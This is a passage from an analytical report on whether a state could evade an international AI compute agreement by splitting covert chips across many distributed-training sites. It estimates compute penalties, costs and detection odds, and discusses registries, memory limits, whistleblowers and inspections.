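In these runs, each doubling of M added a larger percentage than the one before, from 0.5% for the first to 5% for the last on the smaller model, whereas a power of M would add the same percentage each time. The larger model did better throughout, but its advantage had narrowed by 64 replicas. Without retuning the settings for each number of replicas, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues saw an even steeper rise on a model with 134 million parameters, 3.8% from eight replicas to 16.

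Comparing two of these results gives an estimate of the wasted compute without a fitted curve. The 512-million-parameter model, trained across 64 replicas, reached a loss of 2.863. The 178-million-parameter model, trained with data-parallel training, reached a slightly worse loss of 2.881 with about an eighth of the compute. The 64-replica run therefore used about seven times the compute that data-parallel training would need for the same loss, whereas the formula would give 2.7 times.

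### Why more replicas learn less

Most of this waste remained in a test that removed the usual suspected cause, replicas drifting apart between exchanges. In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) had replicas average their weights after every step, with no outer momentum. On a 178-million-parameter model trained with AdamW, the loss still rose from 2.880 with data-parallel training to 3.157 with 64 replicas. With H = 30 and outer momentum it rose to 3.208, so about five-sixths of that increase had appeared without any drift.

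The cause is that each DiLoCo replica's optimiser works on its own gradient before the averaging, whereas a single site averages all the gradients first and its optimiser then turns the result into a step. A crude optimiser might move each weight by one unit, up or down, according to the sign of its gradient. If two replicas had gradients of 3 and −1 for some weight, they would take opposite steps that cancel, while a single site would average the gradients to 1 and take a full step. AdamW is less crude, but it also rescales each gradient before the averaging. With the total batch fixed, each of M replicas processes only 1/M of the text, so the variance of its gradient is M times as large and more of its steps follow noise.

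More frequent exchanges would not fix this, but a different inner optimiser can help. SOAP and SPlus rotate each gradient into directions in which its noise is roughly uncorrelated, then even out the size of the steps in those directions. The noise is no longer concentrated in a few directions, and averaging removes it more evenly. The table gives losses for a 512-million-parameter model with H = 30. The penalties come from comparing these losses with those of data-parallel runs at 178 million and 512 million parameters, which differ about eightfold in compute.

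| Inner optimiser | Data-parallel | 8 replicas | 96 replicas | Penalty at 96, same optimiser | Penalty at 96, against data-parallel SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.646 | 2.691 | 2.958 | over 8 | over 8 |
| Muon | 2.586 | 2.615 | 2.787 | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| SOAP | 2.563 | 2.579 | 2.676 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| SPlus | 2.610 | 2.610 | 2.663 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

SPlus loses the least as the number of replicas grows, only about 2% at 96 replicas. But a single site would choose SOAP, and compared with SOAP the penalty is a factor of 2.4. The single-site runs also lacked outer momentum, so the true penalty may be somewhat higher. Even so, changing the optimiser cut the wasted share of compute from more than seven-eighths to less than three-fifths. No change of interval in these studies reduced it nearly as much.

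Horoi and colleagues' method, IsoLoCo, changes the outer step instead. It breaks each matrix of averaged updates into its separate directions and gives them all the same strength, so that a few strong ones cannot dominate. With 64 replicas and 512 million parameters, it lowered the loss from 2.863 to 2.716. The benefit shrinks when replicas exchange updates less often. With eight replicas and 178 million parameters, its loss was 0.061 lower than DiLoCo's at H = 30 but only 0.017 lower at H = 240. Google's team tried merging updates the same way in Decoupled DiLoCo and found that plain averaging worked better.

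It is unclear how far this applies to a large model. With 128 replicas, each replica of the 178-million-parameter model had only 4,096 tokens per step, or two passages of text. Large runs use batches of tens of millions of tokens, and a batch of 60 million split among 1,000 replicas would give each one 60,000. That is almost twice what each replica of the 512-million-parameter model had when there were 64 of them. If the penalty comes mainly from noisy small batches, as the analysis by Belilovsky and colleagues suggests, a large model could be trained with many more replicas than a small one before the penalty grows. The outlook for a programme with hundreds of replicas is much worse if the penalty comes from the number of replicas itself.

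Nobody appears to have trained a model with billions of parameters on hundreds of replicas, so forecasts for programmes of that size are extrapolations. Rahman, who simulated evasion of an agreement, took the penalties from experiments with at most 16 replicas and 16 billion parameters and applied them to up to 250 times as many replicas.

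## How much training a divided covert chip stock could deliver

An analyst with an estimate of a state's hidden chips can turn it into an estimate of training with one line of arithmetic:

effective compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time ÷ compute penalty.

The first four terms give the number of operations the chips perform. Dividing by the penalty gives the compute a single site would need to reach the same loss. The peak speed comes from *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a post from MIRI, the research institute behind the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted. It gives 15,840 trillion operations a second for 16 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, or 990 trillion per chip.

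Suppose a state has hidden 10,000 H100-equivalents and runs them at 40% utilisation for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

10,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

The chips perform that many operations however the state divides them, as long as the links are fast enough, but the division changes how much those operations contribute to training.

| Sites, with one replica each | Compute penalty | Effective compute (FLOP) |
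|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| 8 | 1.5 to 1.6 | 2.1 to 2.3 × 10^25 |
| 625 | 3.5 to 4.6 | 0.75 to 1.0 × 10^25 |

The lower penalty in each range extends Epoch AI's factor of 1.5 for eight replicas, and the higher penalty comes from the joint formula that Charles and colleagues fitted. The row for eight sites is therefore based on measurements, while the row for 625 sites is an extrapolation.

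By these figures, splitting the stock across eight sites wastes a little over a third of it, and splitting it across 625 wastes about three-quarters. A state that used only sites of the smaller size would need three to four times as many chips to match the output of the eight sites, because each extra site adds a replica and raises the penalty.

### Which assumptions matter most

The table shows how far the result for 625 sites moves when one assumption changes and the rest stay the same.

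| Assumption | From | To | Effective compute changes by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link speed at each site | 0.9 Gbps | 60 Mbps | 15 |
| Duration | 100 days | 740 days | 7.4 |
| Number of chips | 10,000 | 100,000 | about 6 |
| Compute penalty | 2 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Utilisation | 17% | 55% | 3.2 |
| Arithmetic | 16-bit | 8-bit | up to 2 |

Link speed has the largest effect. With 100 inner steps between exchanges, 4-bit values and batches of 60 million tokens, 10,000 H100s need about 0.9 Gbps at every site to send their updates as fast as they compute them. Over home connections, the chips would be computing about 7% of the time. Slow links are also the easiest problem to fix, since a state can pay for faster lines.

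A state that spreads the same training over two years needs fewer chips. A smaller stock produces updates more slowly, so the links between sites can be slower too.

Most of the research has focused on the penalty, but it matters less than either of these. Its range is wide, from 2 to 7. The low end extrapolates Google's most favourable comparison, at 2.4 billion parameters, to 625 replicas, and the high end is the penalty already measured in a small model with 64 replicas.

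Assumptions about numerical precision and utilisation can change a legal judgement. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach their limit of 10^24 FLOP, and they call this "somewhat impractical". They assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which they describe as optimistic. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, the same chips would take five years.

Nobody outside a covert programme would know how many chips it had, and public records have large gaps. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. The 10,000 chips in the example are about 0.05% of the total, and that many or many more could go missing without anyone noticing.

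The example also leaves out memory. A budget of 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP suits a model of about 530 billion parameters, but a small site can hold only about 90 billion. If each of the 625 sites has to hold the whole model, the state must train a model of the smaller size on some 63 trillion tokens, 34 times the optimal amount for a model that size. This reduces the effective compute to roughly 2 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The lower figure applies if all of that text counts as overtraining, and the higher if only the text that the replicas make good use of counts, which seems more reasonable. With eight sites, memory is not a constraint, because each site can hold any model the stock could train.

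### Rahman's simulator

Rahman's study, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, automates this kind of calculation with a simulator. Given a target amount of compute, a link speed and a limit on the size of each site, it searches for the cheapest hardware that reaches the target. It applies two main discounts. The first, η, is the share of the arithmetic that remains useful after losses from compression, division among replicas and long intervals between synchronizations. The second, χ, accounts for the inefficiency of training a small model on too much text.

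For a target of 10^25 FLOP over average American internet connections, η is 0.36 and χ is 0.63. Rahman states the target in local-equivalent compute, which is the compute left after applying η. The chips therefore perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations to reach 10^25. The resulting model is as good as one that a single site could train with about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a quarter of the number the chips performed.

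The next table lists Rahman's headline costs for networks of small sites alongside three compute thresholds. Scher and colleagues propose banning training above the first. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the second poses systemic risk, and California's SB 53 puts duties on developers of models above the third, but neither law bans such training. The single-site costs are based on Rahman's statement that distributed training costs about three times as much as single-site training at 10^25 FLOP, and on the assumption that single-site costs rise in proportion to compute.

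| Threshold (FLOP) | Source | H100s to reach it in 100 days at one site | Rahman's cost, small sites | Approximate cost, one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | 290 | $1.6 million | $1 million |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 2,900 | $31 million | $10 million |
| 10^26 | SB 53 | 29,000 | $3.8 billion | $100 million |

Rahman's figures cover hardware only. Buildings and staff would come on top, and both would cost more with many sites than with one.

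Cost rises much faster than compute. A tenfold increase in compute, from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, multiplies the cost by about 120. Rahman estimates that a model on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which lies between the two, would cost roughly $441 million. With a fixed time limit, more compute requires more sites, and more sites lower η. Larger models also become too big for a single site, so the simulator probably has to split them across pipelines of sites, where chips spend much of their time waiting.

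Slow links have a similar effect. All the runs in this table reach 10^25 FLOP after the first discount.

| Link speed | Hardware cost | Compute after both discounts (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbps | $2.8 billion | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| 30 Mbps | $119 million | 6.2 × 10^24 |
| 100 Mbps | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 300 Mbps | $19 million | 4.5 × 10^24 |
| 1 Gbps | $13 million | 5.7 × 10^24 |

Rahman's search minimises the cost of reaching a threshold, so with fast links it picks cheap hardware and a small, overtrained model. A state that wanted the best model would spend its money differently. The average home connection uploads at 57 Mbps in the United States and 47 Mbps in China. Rahman's costs at those speeds are $31 million and $34 million respectively, close to the figure for 100 Mbps.

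### Passing a threshold and getting a good model

A legal threshold in FLOP counts every operation, including those that improve the model little. Counted this way, Rahman's 10^25 run would pass the threshold after about nine months of its two years. Rahman's cost estimates are therefore too high for a state that only wants to break the rule, and too low for one that wants a model as good as 10^25 FLOP would suggest.

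The difference is largest at 10^26 FLOP, where χ is only 0.21 because the model sees about 50 times the optimal amount of text. A single site could match the $3.8 billion network's model with about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of well-balanced training, which would take about $20 million of hardware at the single-site costs above. A state that used only small sites would therefore pay nearly 200 times as much for the same quality.

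### How well the extrapolation holds up

Rahman extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 replicas to thousands of sites. For a few dozen replicas, Rahman's penalties are higher than Google's, and so more cautious. The 10^25 run over American connections uses 34 replicas with 20 inner steps between exchanges. Its η of 0.36 amounts to a penalty of 2.7, while Google's joint formula gives 2.3 even for a longer interval of 30 steps.

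The simulator's penalty is smaller when replicas exchange data often. With 16 replicas and two inner steps between exchanges, η is 0.82, a penalty of 1.2. Tests by Belilovsky and colleagues, where averaging after every step removed little of the waste, suggest that this penalty is too low, at least for small models.

For a large model, the amount of training delivered depends on whether compute is wasted because each replica's batch is small or because there are many replicas. If small batches are the cause, the penalty could stay near or below the power law, because a batch of 60 million tokens split among 625 replicas would still give each about 96,000 tokens per step. If the number of replicas is the cause, 625 sites would waste more than the six-sevenths of compute that Horoi and colleagues' 64 replicas wasted, and the 10,000 chips would deliver less than 5 × 10^24 FLOP before any discount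 for memory. An experiment with a few billion parameters and a hundred replicas would help to settle this, and a well-funded laboratory could afford it.

Rahman treats Covenant-72B as validating the simulator because the model matched LLaMA-2-70B after training on far less text. This is weak evidence because the benchmark scores could not have revealed even a large compute penalty, as an earlier section showed.

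With cautious values for the damage from compressing activations between pipeline stages, a network of 2,000 sites has 49% less quality-adjusted compute than with Rahman's best guesses. The conversion from loss to compute is also uncertain, because the loss formula is based on models trained with up to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Rahman notes that this error could go in either direction.

The assumption about duration deserves more attention than it gets. Rahman allows 740 days, using a formula that Epoch AI published in 2022:

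T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I).

The three terms are the natural logarithms of the yearly growth in hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. If growth is fast, a long run isn't worthwhile, because a shorter run that starts later on better chips will overtake it. At present rates of 1.37-fold, threefold and 3.5-fold a year, the longest worthwhile run is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that an agreement would slow growth to 6%, 50% and 3% a year, which would extend the limit to two years.

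Nearly all of the remaining growth is in software, the hardest kind for an agreement to stop. If software kept improving threefold a year while the other two slowed as assumed, the limit would be about ten months. A covert programme might run for longer if no rival could overtake it, but investigators would then have more time. Rahman acknowledges this and says that even six-month runs would far exceed the thresholds. But they would need at least four times the hardware, and the headline costs would rise accordingly.

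Rahman's assumption that fresh text never runs out is generous too, above all for the largest runs.

None of these doubts affects the lowest threshold. The 10,000 chips in the example perform 34 times the 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues would allow, so the penalty would have to exceed a factor of 34 to bring the effective compute below that limit. No published experiment shows a penalty close to that size. The doubts do matter a great deal for whether such a stock could produce a model near the current frontier.

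### Comparison with current frontier runs

The eight-site result, about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, is close to what Epoch AI says a volunteer network the size of Folding@home could perform in 100 days. Epoch AI puts that amount in the same range as the training compute of GPT-4, Llama 3, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Claude 3 Opus, which were leading models in 2023 and 2024. Until recently, an analyst would have added that leading models had since come to use far more compute.

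Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) disclosed that most of Anthropic's Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes the further remark that many "used considerably less", and adds that the figures include reinforcement learning.

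The example stock reaches about a third of the 10^26 ceiling at one site, a fifth over eight sites and a tenth or less over 625. A covert programme with eight sites could therefore have matched the effective compute of some Claude models, though Anthropic has not said how far below the ceiling those models are.

The example stock may not be able to train the largest models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that the statement covers only most Claude models, so the biggest may have used more compute. Nesov suggests 3 × 10^26 FLOP as a possible figure for Claude Fable 5.0 and estimates that matching it would still take about 10^26 FLOP, even with the efficiency gains made since then. The example stock would take nearly a year to perform that many operations at a single site.

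How good a model a state gets from its compute also depends on its training methods. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors. A state without Anthropic's methods would get a weaker model from the same chips. If it could steal or reproduce them, the penalty for dividing its chips would matter less. If efficiency triples each year, which Rahman takes as the present rate, about 15 months of progress would make up for a fourfold penalty. At the 50% a year assumed under an agreement, it would take almost three and a half years.

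McCandlish also concludes that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOP on its own could miss capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. The example stock's 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP is above the lower threshold and below the higher one, whether the chips are at one site or 625.

All this concerns pretraining. Reinforcement learning can improve a model greatly without changing the pretraining loss that Kaplan plots. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but Radar Digital reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 149 on that index, against 137 for GPT-4.5, which had the better pretraining result. If a state started from a published model and spent its hidden chips on reinforcement learning, the penalties in this section would apply to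 only part of the work and could overstate what the state would lose by dividing its chips.

Even after a successful run, the state would have a much smaller programme than a leading company. Going by Epoch AI's estimate of its training speed, Microsoft's largest site could do the 10,000 chips' 100 days of training in a little over a day. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Rahman's $3.8 billion network would cost about as much as Anthropic spent in five weeks of that quarter, and the $31 million one about as much as it spent in seven hours. Like frontier developers, a covert programme would also need some of its chips for experiments, failed runs and running the finished model, so the example's 100 days of uninterrupted training are optimistic.

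Even so, some commentators see the Anthropic figures as bad news for any agreement that relies on monitoring chips. backslashN worries that unmonitored compute is already close to dangerous, and another participant in that discussion concludes that covert projects are easier than was assumed in one prominent plan for a pause. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require, which nobody knows.

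### Why a few medium-sized sites might suit a state better

The planners would do better to split their chips among a handful of sites than among hundreds. With fewer sites, the penalty is smaller and no compute is wasted on overtraining. For a given total computing power, each site needs the same link speed however many sites there are, and eight fast lines are easier to arrange than 625. The planners could also rely on published measurements, whereas nobody has tried training with hundreds of replicas, and they would be testing it on their only stock of chips.

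The first few divisions also do the most to hide the stock from satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect a facility once it reaches about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. In one building, the example stock would be right at that threshold. If it were split across a few sites, each would be well below the threshold, and further division would do little more to hide it from satellites. Scher and colleagues consider data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents hard to hide, so a stock of that size would have to be divided to stay hidden.

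*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the danger from this kind of programme as many separate clusters of about 5,000 chips. Many existing data centres have enough power to host one, so a state might not have to build anything. Epoch AI, by contrast, considers compute easy to track even across many smaller data centres if dedicated fibre connects them. But that judgement concerns companies that build openly. A state would have reason to avoid such conspicuous links, and with DiLoCo it could train without them.

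Medium-sized sites have two drawbacks. If inspectors find one of eight, the programme loses an eighth of its chips, while losing one of 625 small sites would barely slow it down. Thousands of AI chips in one undeclared hall are also hard to explain, whereas the operator of a small site could, as MIRI points out, deny that it belonged to anything larger. That deniability could persuade a private developer trying to look law-abiding to choose small sites. A state that has already chosen to break an agreement may care more about the model it gets and how many people have to keep the secret.

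## Whether many small sites are harder to detect

Splitting a stock of chips among many buildings makes each building harder to find, but it also gives investigators more buildings, purchases and people to look for. Whether splitting helps a state hide its chips depends mostly on which methods the investigators use.

### What division hides

10,000 H100-equivalents in one building draw about 10 megawatts. Such a site needs a substation and heavy cooling equipment, and it gives off enough waste heat to show up in thermal images. A site with 16 H100s has none of these features. Its chips draw about 11 kilowatts, as much as 16 American homes, based on a comparison by Scher and colleagues.

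Their draft agreement comes with ratings of how useful each detection method would be to foreign inspectors at different cluster sizes. The table gives some of these ratings, with cluster sizes in H100-equivalents.

| Method | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | very useful | somewhat | — | — |
| Power monitoring | very useful | — | — | — |
| Inspections | very useful | very useful | very useful | somewhat |
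| Supply-chain records | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| Black-market monitoring | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| Whistleblowers | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| Interviews and human intelligence | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat |

These ratings are judgements, since nobody has yet had to search for such sites, but the pattern makes sense. Methods that rely on the size of a building fail for sites of around 1,000 chips, while methods that rely on purchases and people work about as well at any size. Total power draw does not fall when a state divides its chips among many sites, but it becomes hard to distinguish from other electricity use. This is one reason Baker and colleagues would rather track chips than power.

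### What division adds

A state that used only 16-chip sites would have to obtain an estimated three to four times as many chips as one with eight larger sites to get the same result (see the previous section). Instead of the example stock of 10,000 chips, it would need 30,000 to 40,000, spread across roughly 1,900 to 2,500 sites.

Each of those sites needs premises, a power supply, an internet connection and someone to install and repair the machines. Rahman points out that a small team inside one secure building can in principle run a centralised cluster, whereas a scattered network needs many workers, any of whom might report it.

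How much this matters depends on the size of the run. MIRI argues that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites and that nobody could keep all of them hidden. Rahman's paper, published soon afterwards, gives much smaller numbers. Its cheapest network has 4,706 sites for 10^26 FLOP, 34 for 10^25 and two for 10^24. A state that only wanted to exceed the draft agreement's limit would therefore be hardly more exposed than with a single site.

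### The chance of discovery

Suppose investigators have the same chance q of finding each site during the run, and that finding one makes no difference to their chance of finding another. With n sites, the chance that they find at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Chance of finding a given site | 8 sites | 100 sites | 625 sites | 2,500 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 1% | 6% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 10% | 46% | 92% |
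| 1% | 8% | 63% | 99.8% | nearly 100% |
| 5% | 34% | 99% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Smaller sites are harder to find, so reading along a row of the table, which holds the chance of finding each site fixed, exaggerates the risk of dividing the compute. A better comparison is how much harder to find the smaller sites would have to be. If investigators had a 5% chance of finding each of eight sites, their chance of finding at least one would be 34%. To keep the overall chance below that with 625 sites, the chance for each would have to be below 0.066%, or about 1 in 1,500. With the 2,500 sites that might be needed for the same output, it would have to be below about 1 in 6,000.

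When q is small, the overall chance of detection is close to n × q. Dividing a fixed stock into sites half the size doubles n, so it helps the state only if q falls by more than half. For satellites, q does fall that much, at least down to the size at which they can't detect sites at all. For leaks and purchase records, q is less likely to fall that much, because even the smallest site needs at least one delivery and one technician.

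The same reasoning applies to the length of a run. Rahman describes a trade-off for a covert developer, in which a longer run gives investigators more time but a shorter one needs more sites. If the risk at each site builds up steadily, the two effects cancel out, because half as many sites running for twice as long give the same number of site-years. Two other effects favour fewer sites and a longer run, because setting up a site carries a risk however briefly it operates, and every extra replica raises the compute penalty.

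### Why the sites are not independent

The sites share many weaknesses because one programme buys the chips, pays the staff and coordinates the training. Their chances of detection all depend on whether investigators have a good source, so the formula is wrong to treat them as independent.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that investigators have no useful lead and find each site with a probability of 0.01%. There is a 10% chance that they have a well-placed source, which raises the probability to 5% per site. The average chance of finding a given site is then about 0.5%. Putting that average into the formula for 625 sites gives a 96% chance of at least one discovery. The true figure is only about 15%, because most discoveries happen when investigators have a source, in which case they would find around 31 sites.

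Finding one site can also lead investigators to others. Rahman argues that inspecting one site may produce evidence that exposes the whole network, and investigators who have seen one site know better what to look for. But finding a site does not prove that a network exists, and sixteen chips alone are weak evidence of one.

The simple formula therefore overstates the chance that investigators find something and understates how much they learn when they do. It also puts too much weight on the number of sites, because an official who knows every address could expose all of them, whether there are eight or 625.

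### The 16-chip threshold

The draft by Scher and colleagues would require each country to register every set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and move it into a declared, monitored facility within 120 days. Countries would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

Splitting a cluster does not make it legal. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work on a task together. 625 small sites training one model would therefore legally be a single cluster of 10,000 chips. The draft also forbids owners to break up a cluster to avoid registration. But inspectors would have to find the small sites and show that they were connected.

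Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 as a compromise, since a lower limit would catch more hidden chips but be harder to enforce. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individual would own that many. Sixteen would also need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, the point at which the draft begins to require monitoring of training runs. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be relatively easy to find and clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult, and they are unsure about clusters of 1,000. They allow for cutting the limit to eight if necessary.

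A weakness of their timetable for finding existing clusters is that it leaves until last the small sites that a divided programme would use. Authorities would deal with clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, and would have two years to find the rest. This order is sensible if each cluster trains alone, since 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But 625 such sites working together over fast enough links could perform that many operations in a day or two.

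Better algorithms would undermine any fixed threshold. If efficiency keeps tripling each year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to drop below a single H100 after about two and a half years to give the same protection. This is a large part of why Scher and colleagues argue for restricting research as well as chips, including research on distributed training methods that could let someone develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities.

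### The memory limit

The original November 2025 draft defined a cluster's size only by its computing power. In April 2026, MIRI announced a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes (GB) of accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. The current draft would require registration for any cluster that exceeds either limit.

Memory limits the size of the model that a site can train alone. The first version of the rule would have allowed an unregistered site to have 50 A100s, which roughly match 16 H100s in computing power but have three times the memory. The new limit would allow at most 16 A100s, which have about a third of that computing power.

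Rahman estimates that the change would cut the largest model that fits at one unregistered site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A developer would then have to overtrain a small model or split a larger one between sites, with the losses described in earlier sections. It would need about five times as many sites to reach the same model quality.

Rahman's paper says that the limit would raise the cost of illicitly developing a 10^25 FLOP model by roughly 50%. A post by MIRI, where Rahman works, says that the limit "nearly doubles" the cost of secretly training frontier-scale models, but it doesn't show the calculation or specify the size of the run. A larger target or an earlier version of the simulator could explain the gap. Until Rahman or MIRI publishes the calculation, the paper's figure is safer to use.

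The added cost also depends heavily on the target. In Rahman's results, the cheapest networks for 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP already consist of sites with 16 H100s, which have exactly 1,280 GB of memory, so the new limit does not affect them. It does affect targets in between, where the cheapest networks use chips with more memory. The limit also does not count servers' ordinary memory, which can hold much of what training has to store.

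The limit places little burden on legitimate users. Research workstations with four to eight graphics cards fall well below it, as does a standard server with eight H100s, which has 640 GB of memory. But newer hardware reaches the thresholds with fewer chips. A single server with eight B200s exceeds the limit on computing power, so it would need registration even if it were the only server at a university site.

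### Chip registries and location checks

Rahman rates several countermeasures separately against private actors and against states, as well as the burden on everyone else.

| Countermeasure | Against private actors | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location verification | high | medium | low |
| Whistleblower programmes | high | low | very low |
| Memory limit | medium | medium | low |
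| Challenge inspections | medium | medium | low |

Rahman judges network monitoring to be very weak against firms and states alike.

A chip registry works just as well against chips spread across many sites as against a single cluster, because it tracks chips rather than buildings. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors follow random samples of chips from the factory to destruction, checking where each one is and who owns it. Suppose a country's registry lists two million chips, of which 10,000 are missing from their declared locations. Inspectors who check 600 chips at random have a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing, whether the missing chips are in one building or 625.

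Baker and colleagues also count chips by who controls them, so one owner's large stock counts as a large cluster even if it is spread over many locations. They suggest that users with only a few chips might be exempt from checks. That exemption would be safe only if inspectors could tell when many small users were really one owner. Scher and colleagues likewise plan to locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor their use. They cite Baker and colleagues and *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin School, in support.

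Registering new chips should be relatively easy because one company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and another, ASML, is the only maker of the machines needed to print them. Older chips are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues believe that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Random sampling cannot reveal that a chip is missing if it was never on the register.

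Location verification would add a technical check. A server sends a chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond cannot be more than 150 kilometres from the server. This would show that a chip was still in the region its owner had declared, though not which building it was in. It would also be a warning if thousands of chips stopped replying.

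A registry could work well against a private firm because the government can demand sales records and punish false entries. But a cheating state controls its own records and can try to tamper with the chips. Today's chips lack location verification, and Rahman notes that many cannot be upgraded to support it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop hardware controls that could resist a capable state with a lot to lose if caught. That estimate may be optimistic, since Baker and colleagues describe several cases of individual researchers with small budgets breaking the security features of leading chip companies.

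Rahman also discusses a mechanism that would allow fast links only within approved groups of chips, and expects it to block the traffic between sites that DiLoCo needs. But DiLoCo was designed to work without fast links, so restricting them alone might not stop it. Requiring chips to renew a time-limited licence looks more promising, because a chip that could not renew would stop working at a site of any size.

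### Whistleblowers

Researchers disagree most about how useful whistleblowers are. Scher and colleagues rate them very useful for international verification at every cluster size. Rahman rates their effectiveness as high against private actors but low against states, and Baker and colleagues call it unclear.

There is less disagreement about whistleblowers at private firms, because an employee can report to the authorities of the same country, which can offer protection and money. Rahman suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal AI chip exports. Rahman would extend them to unauthorised training runs.

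An employee of a secret state programme would have to inform a foreign government or an international body, which is far riskier. Rahman's low rating reflects how hard it is for one country's programme to reach such people. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement under which all parties would offer asylum to informants and their families, and punishing them would be a violation. They also argue that governments would only sign such an agreement if fear of AI were widespread, so some insiders would share that fear. This is plausible, but a state could choose staff who do not.

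Baker and colleagues likewise point out that a violator might rely on a small, carefully vetted group that it keeps under surveillance. Training a leading model has so far taken hundreds of people or more. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini. AI systems may soon take over much of the engineering, which would shrink the group that has to keep the secret. People would still have to build and maintain the sites, and splitting the compute across more sites increases that part of the workforce most. But people who look after a single small site may know little about the rest of the programme.

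### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection is a visit at short notice to a site that another country finds suspicious. Rahman cites as a precedent the American and Russian inspections of each other's nuclear facilities, which took place 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a country would have to give inspectors access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search anyone leaving it, which matters because a small site would not take long to empty. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

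With so few visits, inspectors would need good leads. If 625 hidden sites were among 100,000 similar buildings, 20 random visits would have a 12% chance of reaching at least one of them. MIRI mentions random inspections as an option, but the draft itself allows challenge inspections only when there is credible information.

More seriously, every challenge inspection needs the consent of all members of the Executive Council, which would at first be the United States and China. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory, so the draft gives inspectors the least power over the two states best able to run a covert programme. A veto would still raise suspicion, because a refusal to cooperate can itself count as a sign of a violation, as Baker and colleagues note. The two governments would also continue to spy on each other.

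Other states could not block an inspection in this way, and a private firm could not block one at all. The firm's own government could send the police without needing the treaty. Rahman recommends inspecting several suspected locations at the same time if a network can continue training after losing some sites.

### Financial records and intelligence

Splitting a covert training project across many sites tends to create more financial records. A private developer would have to buy millions or billions of dollars' worth of chips, rent many premises and pay the staff, and Rahman considers purchases on this scale easy to detect in a market economy. Investigators already look for people who break up large payments to stay below reporting limits, and they could look for chip purchases split up in the same way.

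Such audits are much less effective against a state, which can pay from a secret budget and decides what its own banks report. Foreign investigators would have to look for traces outside the country, such as orders placed with foreign suppliers or black-market deals. A state with its own chip industry would leave fewer such traces.

The remaining option is conventional espionage, which does not need the suspected country's cooperation. International inspectors have often relied on intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which used information from member states to investigate Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment and to demand a special inspection in North Korea. But according to Baker and colleagues, third parties find such evidence hard to check. Smaller countries might have to trust the United States and China to catch each other.

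### How much should governments worry?

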